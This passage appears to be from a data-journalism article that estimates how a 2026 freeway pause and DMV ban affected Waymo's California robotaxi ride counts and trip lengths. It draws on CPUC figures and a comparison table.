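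Waymo responded that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. Despite this overall record, the DMV banned Waymo from freeways because of one repeated fault. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has given no timetable.

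### Did freeways raise the ride count?

Freeway service contributed little to the rise to 500,000 weekly rides. By March 26, 2026, Waymo had offered freeway rides for about four months, at first only to some riders. California added 10,600 weekly rides between November and March. Even if freeway service produced all of those rides, that would be about 2% of the national increase.

Freeways also had less effect on trip length than one might expect. The average California trip grew from 3.0 miles in October 2024 to 3.6 in October 2025, or about 0.05 miles a month, before the public could take freeway rides. Over the next six months it grew at the same pace, to 3.9 miles. After the May pause, it shortened by only about 0.05 miles between April and June. Some passengers probably took the same long trip on surface streets.

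The pause is a better test of the ride count, because it began on a known date and applied to every passenger. California's weekly rides fell from 330,400 in April to 328,500 in May and 314,700 in June. Comparing this June with the one before shows how different the two interruptions were:

| Month | California rides a week | Average number of idle cars | Average wait between rides |
|---|---|---|---|
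| May 2025 | 197,700 | 361 | 18.4 min |
| June 2025 | 136,100 | 259 | 19.2 min |
| May 2026 | 328,500 | 522 | 16.0 min |
| June 2026 | 314,700 | 534 | 17.1 min |

In June 2025, the number of idle cars dropped along with rides, but in June 2026 it rose slightly while rides fell 4%. Waymo had cars available that month, but fewer people took them. Some customers may have wanted a Waymo only when it could use the freeway, though an ordinary summer lull could also explain the pattern.

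Waymo provided 15,700 fewer weekly rides in California in June than in April. If weekly rides had kept growing by about 6,700 a month, as they did between November and April, June's count would have been 29,000 higher. The freeway pause therefore reduced Waymo's California rides in June by at most 5% if rides would otherwise have stayed at April's level, or at most 8% if they would have kept growing.

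The freeway closure explains the rest of the summer less well. California averaged about 288,000 weekly rides in July and August, another 27,000 below June, even though freeways had been closed throughout June and started to reopen at the end of July. Most of the drop from a closure should come at once, unless customers left gradually as they learned that their usual trip had become slow. Hubbard notes that the dip lines up with the pause, but the pause matches only when the dip began, not how far rides fell.

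September's jump to 357,000 weekly rides is equally hard to attribute to a single cause. Freeway access was returning, but the CPUC had also approved the larger California territory and paid rides in the Ojai on August 14 (CPUC, 2026). Waymo opened in San Diego in September, but with so few cars that the city could have added only a few thousand rides a week.

The Ojai may have mattered more than either freeways or San Diego. Before the approval, Waymo probably reported its free Ojai rides under the CPUC's pilot program, where it redacts the totals. Most of the vehicles that Platform Aeronaut identified in the pilot filing for early 2026 have Chinese serial numbers, as the Ojai does. Once Waymo could charge, those rides would have moved into the published count, and from August 19 anyone could book the vans. If 200 vans were each giving 20 rides a day in California, and both numbers are guesses,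 they gave 28,000 rides a week. That is two-fifths of the 69,000 that the state gained in the rebound, and it could have happened without freeways.

Data on trip length support the same conclusion. Hubbard had said beforehand that a recovery in both trips and trip length would support the freeway explanation, and both did recover. But the average trip reached 4.25 miles in the third quarter, well above its level before the pause, even though freeways were closed to most riders for the first month of the quarter. Hubbard concludes that longer trips are "probably about more than freeways" and suggests the larger service area and airport trips as other causes.

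If the November halt has the same effect as the May pause, Waymo will lose at most 17,000 to 30,000 of the 357,000 weekly rides it had in California in September, plus an unknown number in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The loss could be larger than in May because Waymo has since expanded to more distant suburbs, where surface streets are a poorer substitute for freeways. The CPUC's figures for October to December will be the first to show the effect, and the CPUC is unlikely to publish them before February 2027.
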